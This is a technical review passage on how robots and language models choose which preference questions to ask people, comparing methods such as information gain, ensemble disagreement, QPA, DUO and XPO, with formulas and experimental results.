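| Evenly split | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Unevenly split | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

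Volume removal scores the identical pair and the evenly split pair equally and ranks the unevenly split pair last, although the answer to that one would be the most informative of the three. Information gain takes about the same amount of computation.

The person's uncertainty in this calculation is a prediction from the Bradley–Terry model. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of how people choose. A pair predicted to be easy could still confuse someone.

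### Tests in simulation and with a Fetch robot

They compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. For each task they simulated 100 people with random weights, and each rule chose from a pool of 500,000 random pairs. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks.

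Especially early on, the simulated people also gave slightly fewer wrong answers with information gain than with random pairs, and significantly fewer than with volume removal. Volume removal evidently produced harder questions than random selection did.

These simulated people followed the same model of choice that the learner assumed, which helps any method built on that model. The tests with real people are therefore more convincing, even though they were small. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 in the task with a physical Fetch robot. The researchers described the features in plain language, then asked participants to rank them to encourage consistent answers. Each person then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in a random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. After every question, they rated how easy the choice was from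 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the options apart.

| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Physical Fetch robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of choosing | Information gain easier | Information gain easier | Information gain easier |
| Pairs that people couldn't tell apart | Significantly fewer with information gain | Significantly fewer with information gain | No significant difference reported |
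| Preferred final behaviour | Information gain | Information gain | Not tested |

For the last row, participants watched the best trajectory under each rule's weights and said which better matched their preferences. The researchers left Fetch out because finding its best trajectory would have taken too much computation. The results from the physical robot are therefore evidence that the questions were easier, but not that they led to better behaviour. The Fetch task was also simpler than in the simulations, since the arm moved directly to its final position and its speed no longer counted.

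### Letting people say "about equal"

Forcing people to choose between two options that look the same produces a random label. Bıyık and colleagues also tried a version with a third answer, "about equal". It assumes that people need a minimum difference in reward, $\delta$, to notice that one option is better:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R(B) - R(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{about equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

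The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped. The experiments used $\delta = 1$. With that value, if the two options are equally good, the answer is "about equal" 46% of the time and each option wins 27% of the time. If A is better by 3 points, A wins 88% of the time, B wins 2%, and the answer is "about equal" the other 10%.

Identical trajectories are no longer the best query for volume removal, because the three answers aren't equally likely. But they still score 0.64, close to the new limit of 0.67. This may help explain why volume removal improved with the extra answer but still learned more slowly than information gain. Under information gain, identical trajectories still score zero, since every $w$ predicts the same mixture of answers.

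Simulated people made fewer mistakes when they could say "about equal", and learning was faster with either rule. Part of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers themselves, since discarding them slowed learning on the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks, though hardly at all on the abstract one. The extra answer still helped when the learner did not know $\delta$. This evidence all comes from simulations, because the studies with people required a choice every time.

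### How good is choosing one question at a time?

Both rules are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without planning later ones. Planning the best sequence is computationally intractable in general, so it matters how far a greedy rule falls short of it.

Sadigh proves that greedy volume removal needs at most $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many questions as the best strategy to get within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the volume that strategy removes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is 2.3, so 23 greedy questions remove on average at least 90% of the volume that the best strategy removes with ten. The proof assumes that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. It doesn't account for errors from approximating the distribution of weights with a sample or from failing to find the highest-scoring pair.

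However, a question can remove volume without teaching the learner anything. If the two trajectories are identical, either answer halves the volume, so ten such questions would remove 99.9% of it.

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues gave a similar guarantee for information gain, assuming that the learner chooses from a finite set of queries and makes no sampling errors. Their 2020 paper drops the guarantee and states that information gain has none. The 2019 argument depended on diminishing returns, meaning that a question is less informative after other questions have been asked. This is true on average for a list of questions fixed in advance. A robot that adapts its questions needs the stronger condition that returns diminish whatever answers it has received so far. Information gain doesn't meet this condition, because an answer can make another question more informative. Finding out that someone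 cares mainly about spills, for example, could make it more useful to ask how far the robot may tilt a plate. Greedy selection by information gain may still work well, as it did in the experiments, but there is no proof of how close it comes to the best strategy.

### When to stop asking

Every question takes some of the person's time and patience. Bıyık and colleagues give each query $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$, subtract it from the query's expected information gain, and choose the query with the highest result. The learner stops when even the best query has a negative result. If $c(Q)$ is 0.1 bits for every query, the learner continues only while some query has an expected gain of at least 0.1 bits.

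Their argument for this rule also uses diminishing returns. A fixed list of further questions can provide no more information than the sum of what each would provide if asked next. If no single question is informative enough to be worth asking now, no fixed list of them is either. But the argument doesn't cover a learner that chooses later questions based on earlier answers. A question that isn't worth asking on its own could lead to several that are, so the rule may sometimes stop too early.

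The cost can vary between queries. In one test, the researchers assigned a lower cost to questions whose two trajectories differed mainly in a single feature, because people might find them easier to interpret. They set the overall level of cost using 100 simulated people and tested the stopping rule on 100 others. The rule stopped close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest. With real users, the designer would have to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth.

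Starting with a demonstration can also reduce the number of questions needed. In their 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues tested this in simulations that used volume removal. One demonstration followed by ten questions did as well as 30 questions alone on the driving task, 35 in a game about landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Fetch task. Using three demonstrations instead of one made results worse on the Fetch task, where good demonstrations are hard to provide, because the poor ones led the learner to put too much probability on the wrong weights.

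### Options too different to compare

In the Bradley–Terry model, a larger difference in reward always makes the choice easier. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also become unreliable when two options are very dissimilar, because they lose a common ground for comparison. Their model gives each person an ideal point, such as a favourite speed, and assumes that people prefer the option closer to it. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the squared distances of the two options from the ideal, then

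$$P(A) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_B - d_A}{s\sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ sets the amount of noise. Dividing by the square root makes judgments noisier when the options are far from the ideal.

Suppose the robot reaching for a plate estimates that the user prefers a speed of 5 metres per second, while the user actually prefers 6. The user should pick the faster option in each of these pairs. The table compares a Bradley–Terry model that penalises squared distance with the new model at $s = 0.3$.

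| Speeds shown (metres per second) | Chance of picking the faster one, Bradley–Terry | Chance of picking the faster one, new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0 and 10 | Almost 1 | 0.84 |

Under the new model, answers about the moderate pair are the most reliable. The two extremes are harder to choose between because both are far from what the user wants. Dissimilar options don't necessarily differ much in quality. For example, a very slow movement and a very fast one can suit someone equally badly.

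Info-Synth, the method that uses this model, places the two options on opposite sides of the current estimate, in the direction where the estimate is least certain. Each option should be roughly one standard deviation from the estimate (in several dimensions, the square root of the total variance). If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, the learner would first ask the person to compare about 2.1 with 7.9. The options move closer together as the learner becomes more certain, although Info-Synth doesn't deliberately look for near-ties as some other methods do. The best distance also depends on the noise, so in practice a numerical search sets it.

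When the options have to come from a fixed set, such as existing texts, Nadagouda and colleagues use the ideal query to narrow down the available pairs, then calculate the information gain only for those that remain. In a test on one randomly chosen person's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, this predicted the preferences about as well as scoring every pair, and chose each question much faster. On synthetic data, Info-Synth estimated preferences more accurately than random queries did. It also beat an earlier method for building queries, clearly when answers were noisy but only barely when they were almost noise-free. In a third test, it tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot so that the robot followed a path with less error than after random questions. Choosing from a pool by information gain sometimes did equally well.

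These experiments mostly test whether Info-Synth finds good queries quickly. None of them measures how consistently people choose between very dissimilar options, so the assumption that distinguishes the new model still needs a direct test.

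## Ensemble disagreement in Atari games and simulated robots

The robots in the previous section learn a few weights on features that a designer has chosen. This works for lane-keeping, but nobody has a short list of features that defines good play in *Space Invaders* or a decent backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the features with a neural network that learns to assign rewards to the system's observations, which brought query selection into deep learning. A neural network has too many weights to track every plausible setting, so Christiano and colleagues trained three networks and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

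### How the rule picks clips

The parts of the system run side by side, but a single query passes through these steps:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, while reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. From recordings of this behaviour, the system draws random pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. It draws ten times as many pairs as people will see.
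3. Each of the three reward predictors estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first clip.
4. The tenth of the pairs with the most varied estimates go to a person, who answers "first", "second", "tie" or "can't tell".
5. The predictors train on the labels collected so far. Each gets its own random sample of them, with some labels repeated and others missing, which helps to keep the three from becoming identical.

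The policy's reward is the average of the three predictors' outputs. A tie counts as half a win for each clip, and the system discards any pair marked "can't tell".

A predictor estimates a preference by adding up its rewards over each clip and putting the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance that a person prefers a given clip never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap in reward.

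If $K$ predictors give the first clip chances of $p_1, \dots, p_K$, with an average of $\bar{p}$, the variance that the rule looks for is

$$V = \frac{(p_1 - \bar{p})^2 + \dots + (p_K - \bar{p})^2}{K}$$

Dwaracherla and colleagues later tried the same rule on language models under the name "infomax". The variance is closely related to information gain. When the predictions lie close together, a parabola fits the entropy curve well around $\bar{p}$, and putting that parabola into the formula for information gain gives

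$$\text{information gain} \approx \frac{V}{2 \ln 2 \cdot \bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})}$$

The variance rule leaves out the denominator. This makes little difference among pairs that average about 0.5. Towards 0 or 1 the denominator shrinks, so the rule undervalues pairs on which most of the predictors are confident and one disagrees. Here are four pairs for comparison:

| Pair | Three predictions | Answer entropy (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
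| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All unsure | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong disagreement | 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.135 | 0.48 |
| Mild disagreement | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| One dissenter | 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

Variance correctly ranks the pair with strong disagreement first and the pair that every predictor puts at about 50/50 last, which entropy alone can't do. But it ranks the pair with mild disagreement just above the pair where only one predictor disagrees with the rest, even though the latter would provide nearly twice as much information.

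Christiano and colleagues call the rule "a crude approximation". They would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, but left that to future work.

### The 2017 results

The policies had to learn eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without seeing the true reward. Contractors read a short description of each task and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. On the robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 labels came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, except on one task, where they did better.

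Results were more mixed on Atari, where each game used 5,500 human labels. With simulated labels, the policy came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong* but never caught up on *Breakout* or *Space Invaders*. Human labels usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. With human labels, the policy did not get past the first level of *Q\*bert*. On the driving game *Enduro*, however, it did better than the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, because contractors favoured any progress towards passing another car.

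The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

All of these runs selected queries by disagreement. To test whether this helped, Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation that replaced the selected pairs with random ones. They kept the number of labels the same, at 700 per robotics task and 5,500 per game, with minor exceptions. In some tasks, selecting by disagreement made the policy worse.

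The paper plots learning curves for each task, but its text doesn't name the tasks that improved or got worse, and later summaries of the curves differ. Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* counts an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. Clarke's *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), an Oxford master's thesis on why the results were so mixed, describes gains on some tasks, no significant difference on others and harm on the rest. Each curve averages only five runs for the robots and three for the games, so I would put little weight on a small difference in any single task.

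The ablation also used a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so it doesn't show whether choosing clips by disagreement selects ones that people find hard to compare.

Other design choices mattered more than how the pairs were selected. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results if they had shown people single frames instead of clips. Choosing better pairs also couldn't have saved much money. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

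### Dropped in 2018, back in 2021

A year later, three of the same researchers stopped using ensemble disagreement to choose clips. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine games and chose the clips at random. They write that uncertainty would ideally guide the choice, but that the ensemble's estimates "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed down the reward model's updates. They report this in a single sentence without figures, so it is weaker evidence than the ablation, but it does reflect the judgment of people who knew the method well.

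*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reached a more favourable verdict. It is a benchmark of two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with simulated teachers that supply the labels. One teacher always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Each of the others differs from it in one way. For example, one reverses 10% of its answers, and another calls clips equal if their rewards are close.

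The comparison of selection rules used Quadruped, a four-legged robot that was the hardest of the walkers to control, with ten runs per rule. The learning algorithm was *PEBBLE* (2021), an earlier method by three of the same researchers. They had already found that selecting by disagreement or entropy worked better than selecting at random on this robot.

| Rule | How it picks a batch | Result on Quadruped |
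| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | At random | Baseline |
| Disagreement | Highest variance across three predictors | Better than uniform |
| Entropy | Highest answer entropy from a single predictor | Better than uniform |
| Coverage | Pairs spread as widely as possible over the robot's recorded states | No better than uniform, and slower |
| Hybrid | A shortlist by disagreement or entropy, then coverage | Worse than disagreement or entropy alone |

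Entropy did well despite its tendency to favor noisy questions. Four of the six simulated teachers never answer at random, which removes much of the noise that would otherwise distort its choices.

Lee and colleagues also counted how often the teacher who allows ties called two clips equal. Disagreement and entropy produced more ties than the other rules but still led to better walking. Learning on this robot also went better with the teacher who allowed ties than with the one who always picked a winner. This agrees with what Bıyık and colleagues found when simulated people could answer "about equal".

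Mistakes were much more damaging. Both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often did badly with the teacher who reversed one answer in ten, and with another whose answers were partly random, depending on the reward gap. Softening the labels, so that no answer counted as certain, barely helped. These tests all selected queries by disagreement, so they don't show whether mistakes would have done less harm with random pairs. Ibarz and colleagues, who used random pairs, estimated that their human labellers made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Simulated errors at those rates had little effect in most of their games but seriously hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare.

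Disagreement has since become a common default, though the evidence for it is rather thin. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it in every experiment because it "reliably" led to the best policies in Lee and colleagues' tests, but they compared the rules on only one robot. In tests of *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers who want different things, picking the highest-entropy pairs from ten times as many candidates brought only a modest gain over random choice. The amount of behaviour each query covered made a bigger difference, as it had in 2017.

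### Is the ensemble any good?

Poor estimates of uncertainty would explain much of this, and three predictors are very few for measuring a variance. Suppose that all the candidate pairs were equally uncertain, and that the three predictions for each pair were independent draws from the same normal distribution. By chance alone, the measured variance of the top tenth of pairs would average 3.3 times the average across all pairs. Those pairs would seem the most informative to ask about, but choosing them would amount to choosing at random.

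It is also doubtful that the networks are independent, because they train on overlapping data. Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between disagreement and actual error, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36, which may have a similar cause. They suspect their ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same language model. Reward predictors for games and robots usually start from scratch, but *PB²* (2025), which trains a population of varied policies, reports that ensembles quickly lose diversity there too.

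Clarke tested whether a better formula for choosing comparisons would help in CartPole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Information gain, entropy and two other rules, one of them close to the 2017 rule, all did about as well as random choice, so the crude formula does not explain why selection failed to help on this task. Clarke's explanation is that CartPole was too easy. It took only about 30 labels to solve, and an ensemble trained on so few labels gives poor estimates of its own uncertainty.

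Selection did help on a harder task, a small grid with one goal square and one square of lava. When the policy moved at random, about 95% of clips contained neither, so random queries mostly compared two uneventful clips. Information gain and the rule similar to the 2017 one selected the useful pairs, and the policy solved the task with fewer labels. This was a toy problem with three runs per rule, but the finding fits the good results on Quadruped, another difficult task.

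However, selection is unlikely to find useful clips if the policy rarely produces them. If one clip in a thousand shows the agent scoring, a pool of 100 candidate pairs (200 clips) has an 18% chance of containing such a clip.

### Odd clips and repeated questions

The predictors in an ensemble tend to disagree about unfamiliar clips, some of which make bad questions. Contractors on one robotics task in 2017 were instructed to expect many "can't tell" answers because the pendulum was often off the side of the screen. The system discards those answers, so the predictors learn nothing from them and may keep disagreeing about similar clips. Unfamiliar clips may also have little to do with what the current policy does.

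*CLARIFY* (2025) tries to remove confusing pairs before measuring disagreement. It represents each clip as a point and uses past labels to estimate which distances between points are typical of pairs that people can tell apart. It keeps more of the pairs at those distances, then chooses the remaining pairs with the highest disagreement. Lee and colleagues' result on ties suggests that filtering can remove too many pairs, at least with a teacher who labels equal clips "equal".

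The third possible cause is repetition within a batch. The variance rule scores each pair independently of the others. If the predictors disagree about a robot landing on its back, every pair containing that landing can score highly, and the batch may contain ten versions of the same question. Clarke notes that batches in the 2017 experiments contained up to 500 pairs. On CartPole, selecting ten pairs at a time by information gain took more labels than selecting one at a time, and batches of ten also did worse on the grid with lava.

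Another of Clarke's tests added 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50. Random choice wasted about half its labels on the copies and needed many more labels to solve the task. Information gain, choosing one pair at a time, was hardly affected, because once the first copy was labelled, the retrained ensemble no longer disagreed about the others. When pairs are chosen in a batch, the ensemble isn't retrained between choices, so the rule can't avoid the copies this way.

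Retraining after every answer is slow, and it is impractical when a contractor delivers labels once a week. An alternative is to choose a batch of pairs that differ from one another, as Bıyık and Sadigh did for driving. Lee and colleagues tried this on Quadruped with hybrid rules, which performed worse than choosing pairs by disagreement alone, even with batches of 100 or 200 pairs. They compared queries by the distance between the robot's recorded states, which may be a poor guide to whether the answers would teach the reward model the same thing.

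## Weak starting policies and queries about current behaviour

A selection rule can only choose from options the policy has produced, and at the start of training those may all be poor. An untrained robot twitches on the floor, and a language model with little training in following instructions may ramble.

Suppose each answer a chatbot writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being good, and it writes a pool of 16 answers to each prompt. The chance that a pool contains at least one good answer is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of pools contain no good answer, so no selection rule can choose one. The table shows how the chance of having a good answer in the pool changes with the size of the pool and the quality of the policy.

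| Chance that one answer is good | Pools of 2 with a good answer | Pools of 16 | Pools of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 81% | 99.9% |

Selection still matters in the few pools that contain a good answer. With 10,000 prompts, about 159 pools would have one. A perfect rule would include the good answer in the pair chosen from each of these pools, while random choice would include it about 20 times. Even with the perfect rule, more than 9,800 labels would go to pairs of poor answers.

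Most of those labels would be close to noise. If the answers to a prompt have scores with a standard deviation of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people pick the better of two random answers about 72% of the time. If all the answers are bad in much the same way and the standard deviation is only 0.1, the figure falls to 53%. A typical pair would then need more than 800 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

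### Better behaviour before the first query

One remedy is to train the policy to imitate an expert before collecting preferences, as Ibarz and colleagues did in their Atari experiments. They argue that random exploration produces clips with so little variety that people can't convey much by comparing them.

The games that are hard to explore benefited most from demonstrations. On *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the policy made no progress from preferences alone. On *Q\*bert*, it did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

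Demonstrations can also supply labels without human comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues paired each clip from the policy's first attempts with a random clip from the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better. The 500 pairs for people to label thus yielded 1,000 additional labelled pairs. These helped on the three games hardest to explore but hurt on *Breakout*, where the expert had missed the best strategy. On *Enduro*, where the expert played rather badly, imitation itself hurt performance.

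The contractors seemed to guide exploration through their labels by preferring clips in which the policy tried something promising. But the resulting rewards trapped the policy in repeating the same behaviour without making progress.

*PEBBLE* uses a remedy that needs no expert. Before anyone answers a query, the robot spends about 10,000 steps learning to reach as many different states as it can. In each state $s$ it earns a reward of

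$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the states it has already recorded. A posture unlike any earlier one earns a lot, and one more twitch on the floor earns little. The robot's behaviour becomes more varied and coherent, which gives people something to compare.

On the four-legged Quadruped, with 1,400 labels from a simulated judge, this pretraining made learning faster and the final walk better. Adding it to a version of the 2017 method also improved results on two of three walking and running tasks. But pretraining of this kind only adds variety to the robot's movements. It can't identify which of the new movements are good, and in a task with a very large number of possible states, the robot may never reach the useful ones.

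Chatbots usually get their start from fine-tuning on answers that people or other models have written, which is closer to Ibarz and colleagues' demonstrations.

### Queries about behaviour the policy has left behind

Many robot-learning methods store past behaviour in a replay buffer and reuse it, because running the robot is slow. If the selection rule also picks queries from this buffer, people may be judging behaviour that the policy no longer produces once it has begun to improve.

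*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is why supposedly informative queries often work little better than random ones. It illustrates this with a simple navigation task in which an agent starts near one corner of a square and has to reach the opposite one. The agent can move at most one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. A simulated judge compares pairs of five-step stretches of movement and prefers the one that stays closer to the goal. The agent gets only eight labels.

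Hu and colleagues ran PEBBLE on this task with three ways of choosing queries. Random choice and ensemble disagreement often selected stretches of behaviour in parts of the square that the current policy didn't visit. Labels there could improve the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent choose its next move. Choosing from the most recent behaviour kept the queries close to the agent's route, and the agent learned much faster.

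They also give a mathematical reason. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the reward model over the states and actions that the policy actually visits, and let $\alpha$ be the error that the learner adds when it estimates long-run reward from those predictions. The total error in judging the policy is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1 - \gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can grow to an error of 1 in the long-run estimate, so accuracy along the policy's own path matters a great deal. Errors elsewhere don't enter the formula. But it only describes how well the learner can evaluate the policy it already has. A much better policy might go somewhere else entirely, and the formula doesn't cover the reward model's accuracy there.

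### Recent queries and hybrid replay

Hu and colleagues' full method, query-policy alignment (QPA), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It draws queries at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last 10. The settings for the PEBBLE baseline allow 100.
2. It uses hybrid replay. When the learner updates its estimates of long-run reward, half of the examples come from those recent trajectories and half from the whole buffer. The estimates therefore get more practice where the reward model has fresh labels.
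3. It cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips with the same label, which gives the reward model more to train on.

The table shows final results averaged over five runs, with a simulated judge. SURF is a variant of PEBBLE that also trains on unlabelled pairs, using the reward model's confident predictions as labels. Both baselines choose queries by ensemble disagreement.

| Task | Labels | True reward, no labels needed | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
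| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 832 | 234 | 400 | 468 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 431 | 496 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 100% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
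| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 92% | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 84% |

QPA could need far fewer labels than PEBBLE. On the walking task for Walker, a two-legged robot, QPA scored 672 with only 60 labels, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. The evidence from the robot-arm tasks is much weaker, because QPA led PEBBLE by only five to seven percentage points and success rates typically had a standard deviation of around 40 points.

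On Humanoid, the hardest task, better queries couldn't make up for having too few of them. When Hu and colleagues halved the budget to 5,000 labels, QPA's score fell from 467 to 79. That was still better than PEBBLE's 28, but none of the methods had really learned to stand.

QPA changes three things at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of queries. In a separate test on the two Walker tasks and Cheetah, drawing queries from recent behaviour by itself improved PEBBLE considerably. QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah with 100 labels from two people, though the labellers were the researchers themselves.

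Hu and colleagues then tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer, in case older experience contained good behaviour that the policy had abandoned. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They attribute this to such queries capturing rewarding behaviour only by chance and using up labels needed for the current policy. The pool of recent experience can also be too small, because clips from only a few trajectories tend to look alike.

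Misalignment can't explain every failure of careful selection. Hu and colleagues point out that the problem doesn't arise in methods that learn only from current behaviour, and the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues was one of these. Ibarz and colleagues also took their clips from the latest round of play, apart from an initial batch. Both teams still found that choosing queries by disagreement sometimes worked no better than choosing at random, or worked worse, so there must be other causes, such as poor estimates of uncertainty.

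### Combining recency, uncertainty and variety

QPA ignores uncertainty and picks queries at random from the recent pool. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep the benefits of choosing both uncertain and recent queries. Its name stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, and the method has a step for each.

**On-policy.** Old behaviour isn't necessarily out of date, since the policy may still act the same way in many situations. DUO therefore scores each stored trajectory by how likely the current policy would be to take the same actions:

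$$O = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action taken in state $s_t$. Trajectories that score below the mean are never selected. Above the mean, the chance of selection is proportional to how far the score exceeds it, so a trajectory two standard deviations above the mean is twice as likely to supply clips as a trajectory one standard deviation above.

**Uncertain.** DUO discards pairs on which all the reward models favour the same clip and ranks the rest by the distance between the highest and lowest predictions. Feng and colleagues present this distance as a more principled measure that works well with small ensembles, but with three models it ranks pairs much as variance does, because the variance always lies between 1/6 and 2/9 of the squared distance. The filter has a larger effect on which pairs are chosen. For example, it discards the earlier pair on which one model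 differs from the other two (0.05, 0.05 and 0.30) but keeps the less informative pair with mild disagreement (0.35, 0.50 and 0.65).

To choose diverse pairs, DUO describes each pair by the difference between the two clips' predicted rewards at every time step. It groups pairs with similar patterns and asks about one pair from each group. Two falls may involve different postures but lose reward in the same way, so one label may be enough for both. The hybrid rules that did badly in Lee and colleagues' tests instead compared the robot's recorded states.

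Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five other methods, including PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. These are the results with a simulated judge that made no mistakes:

| Task | Label budget | Result for DUO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, walking | 200 | Best final score |
| Cheetah, running | 200 | Slightly behind QPA |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | Clearly best, close to training on the true reward |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | Clearly best |
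| Opening a drawer | 4,000 | Clearly best |
| Opening a door | 4,000 | Same final success as the others, but faster |
| Opening a window | 400 | Clearly best |

On the door task, DUO needed only about 2,760 labels, while the other methods used nearly their whole budget. When the judge sometimes gave wrong answers, DUO did slightly worse than QPA on Quadruped, and the pattern on Walker was similar. With the remaining kinds of imperfect judge, DUO did better than almost all the other methods.

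Timing accounts for part of DUO's advantage. Its diversity filter often leaves fewer pairs than the batch allows, so the labels last longer and more of them go to later versions of the policy. Feng and colleagues checked this by spreading out the other methods' labels on Quadruped. All of those methods improved, though DUO stayed ahead. This suggests that developers could get some of the benefit by saving some of their labels for later in training.

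Removing any of the three steps made DUO worse. In a test with a real person, Quadruped had to stand up and wave a hind leg. After 150 labels, it succeeded in all ten trials with DUO but could hardly stand with PEBBLE. The test had only one participant, who already knew the task.

These results don't show that queries about current behaviour are enough for a truly weak policy. DUO and QPA both build on PEBBLE, which starts by pretraining the policy to behave in varied ways. The underlying learning algorithm also rewards the robot for varying its actions, and QPA did worse when Hu and colleagues removed that reward. They consider exploration by the policy useful, but exploration by the queries wasteful when labels are scarce.

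### When the policy never produces the best answer

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that language models need deliberate exploration too. In the usual online version of DPO, the policy writes two answers, a judge picks the better one, and training updates the policy before it writes the next pair. The only exploration comes from the policy's own randomness. If the policy almost never writes the best answer, the judge will rarely see it, so DPO gets few labels that would make it more likely.

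They prove that this can happen even with just two possible answers. Their example uses a small $\tau$, the weight on drift from the reference policy, so the best policy would be free to move far from where it started. The reference policy gives the better answer a tiny probability. With a probability that doesn't shrink as $\tau$ does, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective for as many as

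$$\frac{1}{2} e^{1/(8\tau)}$$

rounds. That is only 6 rounds when $\tau$ is 0.05, but about 259 when it is 0.02 and 134,000 when it is 0.01.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\text{DPO loss} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i)$$

Each $\tilde{y}_i$ is an answer from the reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Training minimises the total, so it tends to make those answers less likely. For example, lowering the probability of one of them from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the second term by $0.59\alpha$. The freed probability goes to other answers, including some the policy has rarely tried. If these turn out to be bad, training on the labels lowers their probability again.

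XPO also changes the query by taking one answer from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, whereas online DPO takes both from the current policy. Xie and colleagues say that taking both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when $\tau$ is small, even if the reference policy covers the good answers well. XPO's query conflicts with a strict rule of asking only about current behaviour, although one answer in every pair is still on-policy.

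Their main theorem says that XPO gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after a number of labels that grows roughly like

$$\frac{C \log |\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The quantity $C$, called coverability, measures how well one ideal mixture of answers could cover everything those policies might write. In the example with two answers, an even mixture covers both, so $C$ is at most 2 however rarely the reference policy writes the better one. The exponential dependence on $1/\tau$ is gone.

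The theorem is less useful for predicting how many labels a real chatbot would need. $C$ can be enormous for long texts. The full bound on the shortfall also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, and this factor is about 400 when $R$ is 3. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss, which is hard to guarantee because the bonus makes the loss non-convex.

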